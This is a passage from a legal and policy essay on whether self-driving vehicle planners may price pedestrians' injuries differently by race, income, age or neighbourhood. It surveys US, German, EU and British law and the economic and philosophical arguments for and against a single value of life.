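If a city runs the vehicles, the Equal Protection Clause applies to its planner directly. A city that entered a lower harm price for Black pedestrians would be classifying people by race, and saving money on damages would be a very weak justification. A private robotaxi company does not normally become a state actor by using public roads, even with a government permit, so a victim would have to find a statute that covers the company.

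Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars programmes that receive federal money from discriminating against any "person" because of race, colour or national origin. The protection is not limited to passengers or customers, so a pedestrian endangered by a federally funded bus service could at least argue that it applies. Title VI does not cover discrimination based on sex or income, and it imposes no duty on companies without federal funding. The victim must also prove that the discrimination was intentional, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

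The Fair Housing Act applies to private companies and protects more characteristics: race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin and having children in the household. But it covers selling, renting and financing homes, and related activities, so it probably doesn't apply to a delivery company that drives faster past someone's house. The Act also covers services connected with a home, so it might apply to a landlord whose automated shuttles inside a housing estate took less care around tenants of one race.

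Section 1981, a civil-rights law from 1866, prohibits racial discrimination in private contracts. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no contract with a robotaxi's operator, so the section's guarantee that everyone has equal benefit of the laws protecting persons and property could matter more to them. In 2003 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Black students sue a private university under that guarantee after its security guards had singled them out. Some other courts require government involvement for such claims. A pedestrian would also have to persuade the court that a low harm price denied them the benefit of a law, which seems untested. The section covers race but not sex, and the plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different without the racial discrimination.

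Section 1981 may have more effect after an accident, because a settlement is a contract. Two retired American football players sued the National Football League over its brain-injury settlement, which adjusted cognitive test scores by race and so made it harder for Black players to qualify for payment. A court dismissed the suit on procedural grounds, but Starr argues that the adjustment was illegal under Section 1981. By the same reasoning, an operator could break the law by offering a Black victim less because of race, even if no civil-rights statute governed how its vehicle drove.

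The federal law on public accommodations protects people who want to use places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. It does not list taxis or delivery fleets. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires private transport companies to serve disabled passengers equally, but a person crossing the road is not a passenger. These statutes could stop an operator from refusing to pick up passengers in a poor Black district, but they give much less protection to the people its vehicles drive past.

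### Poverty, unemployment and age

Earnings-based prices mostly depend on characteristics, such as poverty and unemployment, that American discrimination law generally does not protect. New York City bars employers from rejecting applicants because they are unemployed, and some states bar landlords from refusing tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but these narrow exceptions do not apply to a vehicle's speed.

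Governments have more freedom to classify people by income or age than by race. Courts usually apply rational-basis review to such distinctions, which requires only that the government had a plausible reason for them. Starr's example of a law that would probably fail is one that banned only people in their fifties from drinking. A city that priced injuries by income could say that it wanted to limit what taxpayers owed in damages, and a court might well accept that. The Supreme Court has been stricter in criminal cases. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), it refused to let a state imprison a man on the theory that his poverty made him likely to reoffend.

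Federal statutes restrict age discrimination in employment (for workers aged 40 and over), lending and federally funded programmes. None of them gives a retired pedestrian a general right to the same care from a private vehicle as a younger pedestrian.

### Using race, using a proxy and producing unequal results

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Three planners that create the same risks could fall into different legal categories, depending on how their operators chose the harm prices.

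If the first planner lowered the harm price whenever its cameras classified a pedestrian as Black, because past payouts to Black victims were lower, that would be disparate treatment, and accurate data would not excuse it. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer broke the law by requiring women to pay more into a pension scheme because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the employer could not treat individual women as examples of their sex. Starr concludes that statistical justifications usually fail wherever the law already prohibits the underlying discrimination. That conclusion may not apply to a private operator that deliberately discriminates against a pedestrian in a setting no statute clearly covers.

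The second planner uses neighbourhood, and its operator knows that most people in the neighbourhoods with low predicted payouts are Black. That knowledge alone usually doesn't prove intent. *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* quotes the Supreme Court's rule that a decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If the operator chose neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, that is intentional discrimination, even if its only aim was to save money. If the operator chose neighbourhood because it predicts payouts, and would have done so whatever the residents' race, the operator probably acted "in spite of" the effect.

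Emails, rejected designs and results could show which of these happened. Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only* describes how federal agencies now use statistics on outcomes to build cases of intentional discrimination against universities. An operator that found a large racial gap, had a cheap way to close it and chose not to would give investigators similar evidence. Someone could also choose one of the proxies discussed earlier because of race, even though those proxies are often wrong about individuals.

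The third planner resembles the file of learned speeds described earlier, whose engineers never considered who lived where. Because nobody intended to discriminate, only a disparate-impact rule could forbid it. That rule would apply only if the burden fell more heavily on a protected group, since a planner that burdened poor people of every race and sex equally would have no disparate impact in the legal sense.

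### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so it first affected enforcement and agencies' own regulations. In September 2025 the federal employment agency told its investigators to close pending disparate-impact cases. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December (Federal Register, 2025). Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that this rule is in tension with the department's July 2025 guidance, which advised organisations with federal funding to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

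The change closest to vehicles came on 11 June 2026, when the Transportation Department did the same. According to the Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (2026), the old regulations barred organisations with federal funding from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. A planner's objective would fit that description. The old regulations also covered choosing sites for facilities, such as a depot that sends vehicles through a minority neighbourhood. The department repealed the first provision and removed the wording about effects from the second, so its Title VI regulations now prohibit only intentional discrimination. Private victims had already lost the power to sue over unintended effects in *Sandoval*, so only the department could enforce those rules before it removed them.

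Disparate-impact liability remains in federal employment law because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission will no longer bring such cases. In housing, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulations on them, but Nixon Peabody points out in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that the claims would remain because they rest on court precedent. Neither rule protects a pedestrian who is not dealing with an employer or a housing provider.

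Several states have moved the other way. Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, describe the new rules for employers:

- California's rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and cover employment.
- New York amended its Human Rights Law on 19 December 2025 so that a discriminatory effect can establish a violation without intent. The sentence that Allen and Timko quote does not mention employment, but a claim still has to concern a practice that the law covers.
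- Illinois has prohibited discriminatory results from AI in employment since 1 January 2026. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, reported that the legislature sent the governor a further bill on disparate impact, SB 3777, in June.
- New Jersey's rules, adopted in December 2025, are the broadest. According to National Law Review's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule*, they cover employment, housing, lending for housing, public accommodations and contracting.

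In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil-rights law. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, lists the guidance's subjects as housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, and does not include road safety.

New Jersey's rules come closest to covering an automated fleet, but a pedestrian would still have to argue that being near a vehicle counts as dealing with a public accommodation. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which is challenging the rules in federal court, complains that they can apply before a practice begins if it would "predictably" burden a protected group. If the pedestrian's argument succeeded, a simulation of the planner might therefore be enough to support a claim.

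The outcome could also depend on how effective an alternative must be. In the earlier example of two streets with harm prices of $3 million and $1 million, using the average price on both would prevent about 17% of the injuries and cost the operator just under 3 cents more per trip. The association argues that, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, a challenger must identify an alternative that serves the business's interests as effectively. An operator could reply that the average price fails this test because of the added cost. Allen and Timko report that in New Jersey a challenger can win even if the alternative is not equally effective.

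### Germany's rule for unavoidable accidents

Germany regulates the vehicle itself, whoever operates it. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows vehicles to drive themselves in approved areas. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

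A planner that multiplied each person's risk by their expected damages would be weighting lives in this sense. The statute does not list the personal characteristics it covers. A government ethics commission proposed a similar rule in 2017 and gave age, sex and physical or mental condition as examples. Income is not among them, but it describes a person, so a court would probably include it. A price based only on location is harder to classify. The manufacturer could argue that location is not a personal characteristic, and the victim could reply that it affects the price only because of who is likely to be there.

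The rule probably does not apply to an ordinary choice of speed. It applies when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, and slowing down on a street usually endangers nobody else. The rule is more likely to apply when a vehicle squeezes between a cyclist and an oncoming car, since moving away from one brings it closer to the other.

Choosing a route also means endangering one group of people or another, so the rule, read literally, could cover the earlier example in which the planner saved $1 million in damages by taking the route with twice as many injuries. But the rule is part of the requirements for the accident-avoidance system, which may not include software that assigns routes to a fleet. The general duty to prevent and reduce harm is a better argument against that route, because the two routes took equally long and the planner chose the more dangerous one only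 to reduce payouts. Still, every vehicle gives up some safety for speed, and the section does not specify how much it may give up.

### Rules and recommendations in the EU

A 2022 European Commission regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains nearly the same prohibition as the German law. It also forbids giving the lives of people outside the vehicle lower priority than the lives of those inside. Both rules appear among the requirements for critical situations, so, as with the German law, it is unclear whether they apply to normal driving.

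In 2020, experts advising the Commission had already made recommendations that went beyond emergencies. They said automated vehicles should not leave any category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, at greater risk than before, and should reduce existing inequalities, for instance by behaving more cautiously around people who are more vulnerable in a crash. They thought behaviour in a dilemma could be acceptable if it followed from the way the vehicle distributed risk all the time, provided that this improved safety and equality between road users. The recommendations would cover speed and route, but they are not binding, and the categories they mention are ways of travelling rather than levels of income.

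The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to examine their data for bias that could affect people's safety or lead to illegal discrimination, but it largely exempts AI systems that are safety components of motor vehicles. The Commission must instead take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer an individual's race. The exemption for vehicle components leaves some doubt about whether that ban applies to a planner's cameras. Even if it does, it would not stop the planner from using them to estimate age or to guess income from clothing.

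EU discrimination law protects people from unequal treatment based on neighbourhood more than American law does, at least when they are customers. In *CHEZ* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, though customers elsewhere could easily read theirs. The court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A harm price based on neighbourhood also affects everyone who lives there. But the ruling may not protect pedestrians, because unlike the shopkeeper they buy nothing from the company involved.

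### The United Kingdom's draft principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles and consider it when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles. The sixth is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should behave safely towards people most at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

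The sixth principle is broader than the German rule because it covers ordinary driving. Its effect would depend on what counts as a group. The department's examples are cyclists and pedestrians, but the wording does not exclude residents of poor districts or people with low incomes.

The baseline also matters. Suppose human drivers injure 4 people per 10 million trips on each of the two streets in the earlier example, and the planner injures 1.00 on one and 2.28 on the other. Both streets are safer than with human drivers, so the operator could say nobody's risk has increased. Residents of the second street could answer that their risk is more than twice their neighbours' and would be lower with equal prices. Under the principle, vehicles should also seek to minimise risk to all road users, which supports the residents' argument, but the principle does not specify how much delay is reasonable.

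Enforcement would need good data. The department decided against a numerical safety target partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Comparing groups of victims would take even more data. The department also left explainability out of the principles, planning to address it elsewhere, so a vehicle could meet them without anyone disclosing its harm prices.

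Britain's Equality Act covers race, sex, age and disability, but not income. Its rules for businesses protect people who want to use a service, so they leave out pedestrians. The ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults. Public authorities, including the ministers who write the safety principles and authorise vehicles, have a wider duty to consider equality in everything they do. The ministers would therefore have to consider unequal risk even where the operator had no such duty.

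### The rules by characteristic

The table shows whether each system would stop a planner from setting a lower harm price for a stranger because of the characteristic in the first column. The German and EU column covers only unavoidable choices between lives. The British column covers ordinary driving, but its entries depend on the final wording of the principles.

| Characteristic | US, private operator | US, government operator | Germany and EU, unavoidable choices | Great Britain, draft principles |
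|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No clear general ban; Section 1981 might apply | Almost certainly banned | Banned | Probably conflicts with principle 6 |
| Sex | No general ban | Needs a strong justification | Banned | Probably conflicts with principle 6 |
| Age | No general ban | Usually needs only a plausible reason; stricter with federal funding | Banned | Conflicts with principle 7 for children and older adults |
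| Disability | No general ban | Restricted by disability statutes | Banned | Conflicts with principle 7 |
| Income | Allowed | Usually needs only a plausible reason | Probably banned | Depends on the meaning of "group" |
| Neighbourhood | Generally allowed | Allowed unless chosen because of race | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "group" |

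## Arguments for and against pricing victims by income or age

An American company could set a lower harm price for poor people without clearly breaking the law, so the people who write its planner's objective have to decide whether that would be justified. Some arguments concern what an injurer should pay after an accident, while others concern how much care it should take beforehand, and income might matter to only one of these questions.

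### Giving people back what they lost

Suppose a surgeon and a lecturer each lose the use of a hand. The surgeon can no longer operate, but the lecturer is back at work within a month. If the law awards them the same sum, either the surgeon's family cannot keep up the mortgage or the lecturer receives money for earnings that were never lost.

In *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman argues that someone who negligently injures another person takes away resources around which that person had made plans, so the injurer should return those resources or their value in money. On this view, fair compensation will differ between victims. Porat raises the practical worry that people who expected more compensation than they thought an injury was worth might stop taking precautions, or even invite accidents. He thinks this worry disappears if people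 value their bodies regardless of income, or cannot affect the risk they face.

These are good reasons to award the surgeon more in damages. They justify driving more slowly past the surgeon than past the other person only if a larger loss of income is also more worth preventing.

### Income as a measure of productivity

Economists often think damages should reflect the victim's income. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that this is often efficient because lost earnings indicate the size of the economic loss. On this view, a driver should take more care around a surgeon, just as a removal firm takes more care with a piano than with a box of towels. If the surgeon dies, the family loses income, patients lose operations and the state loses tax revenue.

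Kaplow and Shavell add that average damages work as well as damages based on each victim's actual loss if injurers know only the average loss, which is roughly true of most human drivers. A planner with a map of incomes has more information, so this argument supports unequal damages more strongly for planners than for human drivers.

But income is a poor measure of what other people lose. Porat cites critics who object that it ignores the pleasure of living and the contribution of artists and others who add little to national output. Income also includes money the victims would have spent on themselves. If only a person's net contribution counted, a retired person living on a state pension could have a negative price, and the planner would count hitting them as a benefit. Hardly anyone would accept that, so productivity can at most add to a basic value that is the same for everyone.

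Adding earnings-based awards to a basic value might not matter much. Suppose the basic value is $10 million and the planner adds the earlier awards for death, $2.72 million for the high earner and $0.76 million for the low-wage worker. In the earlier speed model, the planner would create 13% more risk on a street used only by low-wage workers than on one used only by high earners. If it used the awards alone, it would create 2.6 times as much risk on the low-wage workers' street.

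### What people will pay for safety

Another argument for unequal prices is based on people's own choices. Richer people pay more to avoid the same risk, and a poor household might prefer cheaper transport to slightly safer transport. *Regressive Effects of Regulation* argues that expensive rules against small risks reflect the preferences of high-income households and in effect transfer money from the poor to the middle class and the rich. If a mandatory safety feature adds $200 a year to everyone's bus fares, a low-wage passenger who would rather have the $200 is worse off.

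This argument is convincing when the people at risk pay for their own safety. Pedestrians don't pay for a passing vehicle's precautions or receive the savings when it speeds up. Some residents of a poor neighbourhood may get cheaper deliveries because vehicles drive faster there, but the operator and customers who are only passing through also share the savings.

A low offer may also reflect how little money someone has more than how much safety would benefit them. Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness to Pay vs. Welfare*, notes that what people will pay for something can differ from how much it improves their lives. Pressman would base damages for a death on the happiness the victim lost, and convert it into money using the injurer's wealth instead of the victim's. A given operator would then face the same price for a rich victim and a poor one who had lost equally happy lives.

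Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, argue that willingness to pay is the wrong measure even by the standards of economic efficiency. Their example is a seriously ill man with $4 million and no family, who does not care what happens to his money after he dies. He has a 40% chance of survival and spends $500,000 on an operation that raises it to 50%. He values life itself, apart from the pleasure of spending his money, at $1 million, so the extra 10% chance is worth $100,000 to society.

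He spends five times that for two reasons. If he dies despite the operation, which happens half the time, he will have no use for the $500,000, so the operation feels half as expensive to him as it is. Surviving also lets him spend his remaining $3.5 million. But if he dies, somebody else will spend it, so society does not lose that money.

For a small risk that a precaution removes entirely, only the second reason matters. Porat and Tabbach's formula is then

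payment = q × (L + w),

where q is the probability of death, L is the value the person puts on life itself and w is the person's wealth. Take two people who both value life itself at $1 million, one with $4 million in wealth and the other with $200,000. To remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, the first would pay up to $500 and the second up to $120. Subtracting the part that comes from wealth, which survives its owner, leaves $100 for each. The correction makes the two values equal by lowering both, so it doesn't by itself give the poorer person more protection.

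Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) disagree in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. They would correct for the first distortion, the discounted cost, but would still let the value of a life rise with wealth because "wealth enhances the utility of living". Porat and Tabbach reply that this treats wealth as if it vanished at death.

Porat and Tabbach seem to be right about wealth, but a planner's harm prices would depend mainly on lost earnings, which they leave for further research. A young doctor with student debts has little wealth but a large future income, and if she dies, nobody inherits the work she would have done. Porat later wrote that if wealth is irrelevant to the value of a life, so is income, but that inference needs a separate answer to the productivity argument. Porat and Tabbach's analysis also leaves out the value of a person's life to relatives, and it covers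 only death. An injured person keeps their wealth, so Porat accepts that willingness to pay would still support somewhat more care towards the rich wherever an accident might injure without killing.

When the loss is money, a poorer victim can justify more care than a richer one. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, considers an uninsured person with an income of $70,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, but removing the risk is worth $583 to this person because they dislike risk. On the same assumptions, it would be worth only about $521 to someone with an income of $200,000, who could bear the loss more easily. An operator that took this into account would be slightly more careful around an uninsured poor person's car than around a rich person's car of the same value. If victims can buy affordable insurance, their income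 no longer affects how much care is efficient.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Someone who accepts that unequal prices are unfair to the poor might still prefer to help the poor in another way. Kaplow and Shavell imagine a 30% income tax and a legal rule that transfers a further 1% of high earners' income to the poor. High earners give up 31 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31% tax, so the rule discourages work just as much. The rule also makes people take too much or too little care, which the tax does not. The state could keep the efficient rule, raise the tax and have money left over. Liscow reports that many people consider this "double distortion" argument decisive.

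For a planner, Kaplow and Shavell's argument would mean letting vehicles drive faster where harm has a lower price, then taxing the savings and giving the money to poorer people. This works only if the unequal prices measure harm correctly, and the argument doesn't establish how much a poor person's injury should count. In the earlier example, two one-mile streets had harm prices of $3 million and $1 million. If those are the true losses, then over 10 million trips on each street, unequal prices save about $570,000 compared with using $2 million on both. If the true loss is $2 million wherever the injury happens, the same unequal prices waste about $710,000. Equal prices would then be efficient, and the argument would support them instead.

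The transfer also has to take place. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing, but admit that in practice relying on taxes might leave a few people worse off. Those people could include the residents of the faster street, because an income tax treats two equally poor families alike even if only one of them lives beside the planner's preferred route.

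### Whether care and damages have to match

Porat objects to courts requiring equal care but awarding unequal damages, on grounds of fairness as well as incentives. He argues that a negligent injurer has to repair the harm that made the conduct wrong, so courts should measure that harm in the same way when they judge the conduct and when they set the award. He does not accept that the lives of high earners are worth more, so he would make the two measures match by equalising damages.

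Coleman replies that equal care is consistent with unequal damages. A driver owes everyone care because everyone has an interest in not being hurt, and a richer pedestrian has no right to demand more care than a poorer one. Once the driver has wronged someone, the amount owed depends on what that person lost.

Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering losses that money cannot repair. In New York City between 1984 and 1993, the average jury award was just over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $500,000 for a herniated disc, although people don't consider a herniated disc half as bad as death. Courts can often order people to stop doing something that threatens an irreparable loss, but they cannot ban driving, so they require reasonable care instead. Geistfeld argues that this duty protects everyone's safety equally, while damages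 only cover losses. He quotes a model instruction for American jurors on compensating for pain, which says "you are not trying to determine value."

The duty also reflects people's equal standing. Geistfeld quotes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who finds it implausible that the risk I may impose on you "depends in any way on the wealth of either of us". A driver can owe the surgeon and the lecturer the same attention even if they would have different claims after an accident.

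Others would give equality a larger role. Keren-Paz, in *Egalitarianism as Justification*, argues that equality should influence whether conduct counts as negligent, which might justify extra care towards disadvantaged people. In *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann see no good reason to separate compensation from wider questions of fairness when doing so produces unfair results. They would probably not be satisfied with equal care followed by unequal awards.

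The weak point in Geistfeld's account is enforcement. If injurers owe less for hurting the poor, something other than compensatory damages has to make them careful. Geistfeld answers that anyone who takes less care because the victims are poor risks punitive damages and perhaps prosecution. Porat objects that courts do not routinely impose either in such cases. Porat is surely right about human drivers, since nobody could prove that a driver sped up because the residents had low incomes. An automated planner's written objective would be much better evidence that it took less care for that reason.

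Strict liability leaves a larger gap because, as Geistfeld accepts, it obliges the injurer only to pay for the harm, so there is no separate duty of care to keep equal. A strictly liable operator could drive faster past poor people and still meet that obligation by paying every claim in full. Equal care would require another rule, or an operator that chooses to use equal harm prices.

Porat, Coleman and Geistfeld all reject taking less care around the poor. An operator can agree with Coleman about compensation and pay a surgeon's family more than a lecturer's, yet give its planner the same harm price for both. Porat's point about incentives then applies to the company rather than the vehicle, because the planner will follow whatever prices it is given, but the company would still save money by changing them to match the compensation it pays.

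### Past discrimination and new injuries

Geistfeld defends lower awards for poor victims on the grounds that the injurer did not cause their poverty. He suggests that if society is responsible for unjust inequality, society should correct it, for instance through taxes. This argument is reasonable for awards but weaker for harm prices, because an operator that uses lower prices for poor people does cause the extra injuries they suffer.

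If employers underpay the women in one district by 20%, and the harm price there is 20% lower as a result, the planner in the speed model creates 18% more risk in that district. Women who have already lost income to discrimination then also face more danger from traffic, and those who survive a serious injury may earn even less afterwards. There is little firm evidence that human injurers respond this closely to damages, but a planner designed to minimise payouts would.

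A defender of income-based prices could propose removing only the part of the gap in prices that comes from discrimination. Blended tables do some of this for children. For an adult with a job, nobody can reliably tell how much of the wage reflects an unfair employer, a poor school or a free choice of career. Using the same harm price for everyone avoids the need to separate these causes.

### Who pays for the larger awards

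Unequal damages can also make poor customers pay for rich ones. Suppose a taxi company insures its passengers against injury and includes the cost in its fares. Half its passengers are high earners, who would each receive $3 million if injured, and half are low earners, who would each receive $1 million. Each passenger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury a year, so the cover is worth $30 a year to a high earner and $10 to a low earner. Since fares are the same for everyone, each passenger pays $20 a year for the cover, and each low earner in effect gives $10 of that to a high earner.

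According to Porat, this cross-subsidy is why Avraham favors basing damages on average income when all customers pay the same price. Otherwise, low earners might stop buying a product whose price includes cover they can hardly use. As more of them left, the average award would rise, and so would the price for those who stayed.

The subsidy to high earners would end if the company charged them more, or if they accepted average damages and insured the rest of their income themselves. The second option seems more practical, because a company cannot easily ask for a payslip before each ride. The subsidy is smaller for injuries that need lifelong care, because awards for those injuries differ less.

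The same thing happens with liability insurance for harm to strangers if drivers pay equal premiums and are equally likely to be victims. With a payout-minimising planner, low earners would pay as much as everyone else towards the cost of accidents, but they would receive smaller awards and the planner would take less care to avoid injuring them.

### Counting lives or counting years

Someone who rejects pricing by income might still think age should matter. The table compares three ways of pricing a death, using four of the victims from the earlier example. The $100,000 per year of life is illustrative, and the last column uses the price that figure gives for a 40-year-old.

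| Victim | Award based on earnings | Years of life left | Price at $100,000 a year | Same price for every life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High earner, 40 | $2.72m | 42 | $4.2m | $4.2m |
| Low-wage worker, 40 | $0.76m | 42 | $4.2m | $4.2m |
| Retired person, 75 | $0 | 12 | $1.2m | $4.2m |
| Child, 6 | $0 | 74 | $7.4m | $4.2m |

Pricing victims by lost earnings ranks children and retired people lowest, while pricing them by lost years of life moves children to the top. The second ranking fits the common view that it is worse to die at six than at 75, because the child loses nearly a whole life. Safety measures can only postpone death, so counting the years gained seems a natural way to measure their benefit.

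Unequal treatment by age is also easier to defend than unequal treatment by income, because everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later. Under a stable rule, each person has the high price early in life and the low price towards the end. Most poor people never become rich, so under a rule based on income they would never have the high price.

The case for valuing lives equally is that the duty not to endanger someone is a duty to that person, however many years they have left. The law does not treat the murder of an old man as a lesser crime. An old person who is killed loses all the life they had left, even if it was only a few years. The argument that everyone gets a turn at extra care when young does not apply to people who are already old when the rule begins, because vehicles never gave them that care.

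Valuing all lives equally also has awkward results. It gives the same weight to a death that shortens a life by a month as to one that shortens it by seventy years. If a vehicle had to endanger either a child or a very old person, many people would want it to protect the child. The German rule described earlier forbids that preference when the choice is unavoidable.

Counting the years of life a victim would lose could make a large difference in ordinary driving. The child's price is 6.2 times the retired person's, so in the speed model a planner would create 3.9 times as much risk on a street used only by retired people as on one used only by children. Discounting future years at 3% would reduce the price ratio to about 3.0 and the risk ratio to 2.3.

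Pricing victims by their remaining years of life could also cancel the extra care that frail people need. Suppose a collision is three times as likely to kill the 75-year-old as either 40-year-old. With one price for every life, the planner treats the risk to the older person as three times as serious and slows down. If it instead weights each risk by remaining years, the 75-year-old's 12 years count as 36, compared with 42 for a 40-year-old. The planner then takes slightly less care around the older person, even though a collision is more likely to kill them.

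Pricing victims by life expectancy can bring back some of the differences that ignoring income would remove, because life expectancy varies by sex and race. Given the six-year gap between Black and white Americans, a planner that used separate tables and $100,000 per expected year of life would price a Black newborn about $600,000 lower than a white one. A blended table that depends only on age would avoid this, though disabled and seriously ill people would still have a claim to the same figure as everyone else their age.

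Much of the extra care that people want vehicles to take around children does not depend on this dispute. A six-year-old is more likely than an adult to run into the road and be injured, so a planner with the same price for every life would already slow down near a school.

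## How to separate the planner's harm price from the compensation owed

Decoupling means setting the harm price in the planner's objective independently of the compensation the law would award. The operator then needs another price, or another way to limit risk, and a reason to keep using it while the damages it pays still vary with victims' earnings.

### One price for every death

When American analysts began weighing lives against the cost of safety measures in the 1960s and 1970s, they valued a life by the person's expected earnings. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* explains that many people thought this too low, because nobody values their family and friends mainly for what they earn. Agencies now use the value of a statistical life, an amount per death prevented that is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If someone would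 pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, because 10,000 such people would together pay that much to prevent one expected death.

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous work, and economists estimate how much of the extra pay is for the risk of death. The Department of Transportation averaged nine such studies to get $9.1 million in 2012, and it raises the figure as prices and real wages grow. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025. The figure therefore depends on how much Americans typically earn, but within a given year it is the same for everybody, whatever their age or income.

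The department prices injuries as fractions of a death, based on how much healthy life an average victim loses. Applying the fractions in the 2016 guidance to the 2025 value gives these prices:

| Injury | Fraction of a death | Price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49m |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78m |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42m |
| Fatal | 1.000 | $14.20m |

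These prices are always higher for a death than for an injury. In the earlier example, faster collisions killed more low-wage victims and disabled fewer, so the average payout fell as the vehicle sped up. If the disabling injuries count as critical, the average price at the regulators' values rises with speed from $9.6 million to $11.3 million, so the planner has a reason to slow down.

These prices are also much higher than most damages. In the speed model, if every injury were fatal, replacing the awards in the earlier table with a price of $14.2 million would make the planner drive 34% slower on a street used by high earners and 52% slower on one used by low-wage workers. Passengers might find that too slow and go back to driving themselves, which could be more dangerous for everyone.

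Nobody knows the right level precisely. In 2016 the department's main figure was $9.6 million, and it told analysts to test values from $5.4 million to $13.4 million. In the speed model, a planner using the lowest value would create about twice as much risk as one using the highest, but it would do so for rich and poor alike.

Some economists object that a single price ignores what people want. Kniesner and Viscusi (2023), in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*, note that a uniform value gives poorer people more protection than they would buy and richer people less. They still recommend it as the starting point, partly because people whose lives get a lower value feel that the government has taken something from them. They make an exception where the people protected also pay. Viscusi once advised that the Federal Aviation Administration should use a higher value than the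 rest of the Department of Transportation, because air passengers are richer and pay for safety through their fares. This exception might cover better airbags for passengers in an expensive taxi, but it wouldn't extend to pedestrians, because they don't pay the fare.

The Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guide to weighing costs and benefits, included distributional weights, which count benefits to poorer people more heavily. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi called the weights the most problematic part of the revision because they would stop the analysis from being a test of efficiency. According to Robinson, the White House finalised the revision in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025.

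### Counting years of healthy life

A price could instead depend on how many healthy years the victim would lose. American regulators tried something similar in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed Clear Skies, a plan to cut pollution from power plants. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* reports that the agency valued people over 70 at $2.3 million each and younger people at $3.7 million. The discount of about 37% came from a 1982 British survey. Kniesner and Viscusi give the age cutoff as 65.

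The analysis with the discount estimated the plan's benefits at $11 billion, compared with $93 billion in the agency's main analysis, though the discount could explain only part of that difference. Older people's groups protested, and newspapers ran headlines such as "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced on 7 May 2003 that the agency would stop using the discount. On 30 May John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office, told other agencies to stop using it too and acknowledged that recent data did not support it.

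Graham still asked agencies to report their results per year of life as well as per life, with a higher value for each year of an older person's life. Even then, the price of a life would usually fall with age. The retired person in the earlier table has 12 years left and a 40-year-old has 42, so each of the retired person's years would have to count 3.5 times as much for the two prices to be equal. If each year counted less than about 2.2 times as much, the discount would be bigger than the one that caused the protests.

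The original Circular A-4, issued that September, told agencies not to vary the value of a life by age but to consider giving estimates per year of life as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

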